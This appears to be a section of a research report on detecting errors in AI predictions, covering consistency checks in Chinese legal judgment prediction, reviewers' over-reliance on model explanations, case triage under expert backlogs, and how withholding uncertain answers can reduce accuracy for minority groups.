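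Gemini ran at its lowest reasoning setting and pplx-decider writes no reasoning, so this resembles a comparison of reasoned and direct answers. But the answers come from different models, whose errors probably overlap less than those of one model answering twice. The result therefore probably overstates how well agreement between one model's direct and reasoned answers would work on the same questions.

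### Statute, charge and sentence

Criminal judgments have natural intermediate steps. Courts in China establish the facts, identify the statute, determine the charge and then set the sentence. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) reports that judges already use predicted statutes and charges as an aid, so a wrong prediction could influence a real decision.

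Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, trained models to write out all four steps and measured whether each step fits the one before. To compare statutes with charges, they gave each pair a value D of 2 if the statute directly governs the charge, 1 if the link is indirect and 0 if there is none. For a set of predicted statutes A and predicted charges C, the score is

consistency = Σ max D(a, c) / (2 × number of statutes)

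where the sum runs over the statutes a in A and the maximum over the charges c in C. If a model cites two statutes and only one governs its charge, the score is (2 + 0)/4 = 0.50. A similar score measures whether the predicted sentence is typical for the charge.

Like the taxonomy check for research abstracts, these scores don't require the true statute or charge, so they could be computed for live cases. Three legal experts rated the reasoning in 800 cases without knowing which model had written it. Their ratings correlated with the automatic scores at 0.64 to 0.72. This supports using the scores to measure reasoning quality, but the researchers used them to train and compare models, not to flag wrong judgments.

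Like the taxonomy check, this one would miss a consistent misreading of the facts, such as a model treating a negligent injury as intentional throughout. It would also raise some false alarms. For example, *Legal Syllogism Prompting* (2023) describes a robbery case in which a model reached the right conclusion but cited Article 266 of China's criminal law instead of Article 263.

Kang and colleagues' counterfactual test comes closer to detecting misread facts. Legal collaborators changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the severity of an injury or the quantity of drugs. The fully trained model changed its statute, charge or sentence in the legally expected direction 83% of the time, compared with 43% before training. If a judgment didn't change after such an edit, that would be a strong reason to review it, but someone with legal knowledge has to choose the fact and know how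 the judgment should change.

In *VERDICT* (2026), a second model checks whether the proposed statute fits the case and can send the case back for another decision. *AR-BENCH* (2026) tests error detection more directly by asking models to find errors in judgments, given the facts, the reasoning and the cited law. No published study appears to have tested flagging errors in judgment prediction by comparing a model's direct answer with its reasoned one, or by checking its proposed statute against the true one.

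### The person who reviews the flag

A flag prevents harm only if the reviewer corrects the error. In the screening example, the second monitor reduces the total cost from 540 to 340 if reviewers correct everything it flags. If they accept the model's label for three of the six flagged misses, the total cost is 490. With the first monitor, the total cost is 575 if reviewers overlook half of the flagged errors, which is higher than with no monitor.

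Showing reviewers the model's reasoning may make them more likely to accept its mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people classified reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Clinicians can be misled too. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI predictions and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Adding image explanations that could have revealed the bias did not significantly reduce this drop. Neither study used reasoning written by a current language model. Such reasoning is more fluent and detailed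 than a highlighted image, so it could mislead reviewers more or give them more to check.

Models that review answers can have a similar problem. In Wu, Tam and colleagues' three-call method, the second call estimated confidence from either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning. Including the reasoning made the estimates less well calibrated, and the final score was better without it in 10 of 12 comparisons.

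As a precaution, reviewers can record their own label before they see the model's, so that they can't simply copy it. They can then read the model's reasoning to look for facts they missed. This takes longer than approving a suggested label, so estimates of reviewers' workload should include the extra time.

Reviewers' time is also limited, so a monitor that flags too many cases creates a queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies how to assign cases when experts have a backlog. Its experiments group cases by how much repeated answers agree and estimate the model's accuracy at each level of agreement. The agreement score therefore doesn't have to be calibrated, and accuracy doesn't even have to rise with it. A hospital or law firm could similarly measure the error rate separately for cases where the model's direct and reasoned answers match and cases where they differ.

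### Uneven effects across groups

Withholding uncertain answers can make the remaining answers more accurate overall but less accurate for some groups of people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on images and text. Some of the models tested had learned shortcuts. For instance, if a medical device often appears in chest x-rays of patients with a disease, a model can learn to treat the device as a sign of the disease. It may then be confidently wrong about patients who have the disease but no device.

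Here is an invented example with 900 patients for whom the shortcut works and 100 for whom it fails.

| | Shortcut works | Shortcut fails | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before flagging | 855 of 900 (95%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 895 of 1,000 (89.5%) |
| Right among released answers | 785 of 800 (98%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 795 of 850 (93.5%) |

The monitor withholds the model's least confident answers. In the smaller group, most of these answers are correct, because the model is most confident when it follows the shortcut, which is usually wrong for that group. Overall accuracy rises by four points, but accuracy in the smaller group halves.

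Jones and colleagues found that the effect of withholding uncertain answers depends largely on how accurate the model already is for a given group. Withholding tends to help groups the model is usually right about, but it can make results worse for groups the model is usually wrong about. When models were trained to be similarly accurate across groups, withholding uncertain answers improved results for every group.

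Checks on intermediate steps could work less well for some groups than for others. A model that follows a shortcut may give the same wrong answer with and without reasoning, and its written steps may repeat the shortcut as a fact. Flags based on reasoning length could also single out patients with long, complicated records, who would wait longer for a decision even when the model is right. Hospitals and courts would therefore need to measure coverage, missed errors and waiting times separately for each group.
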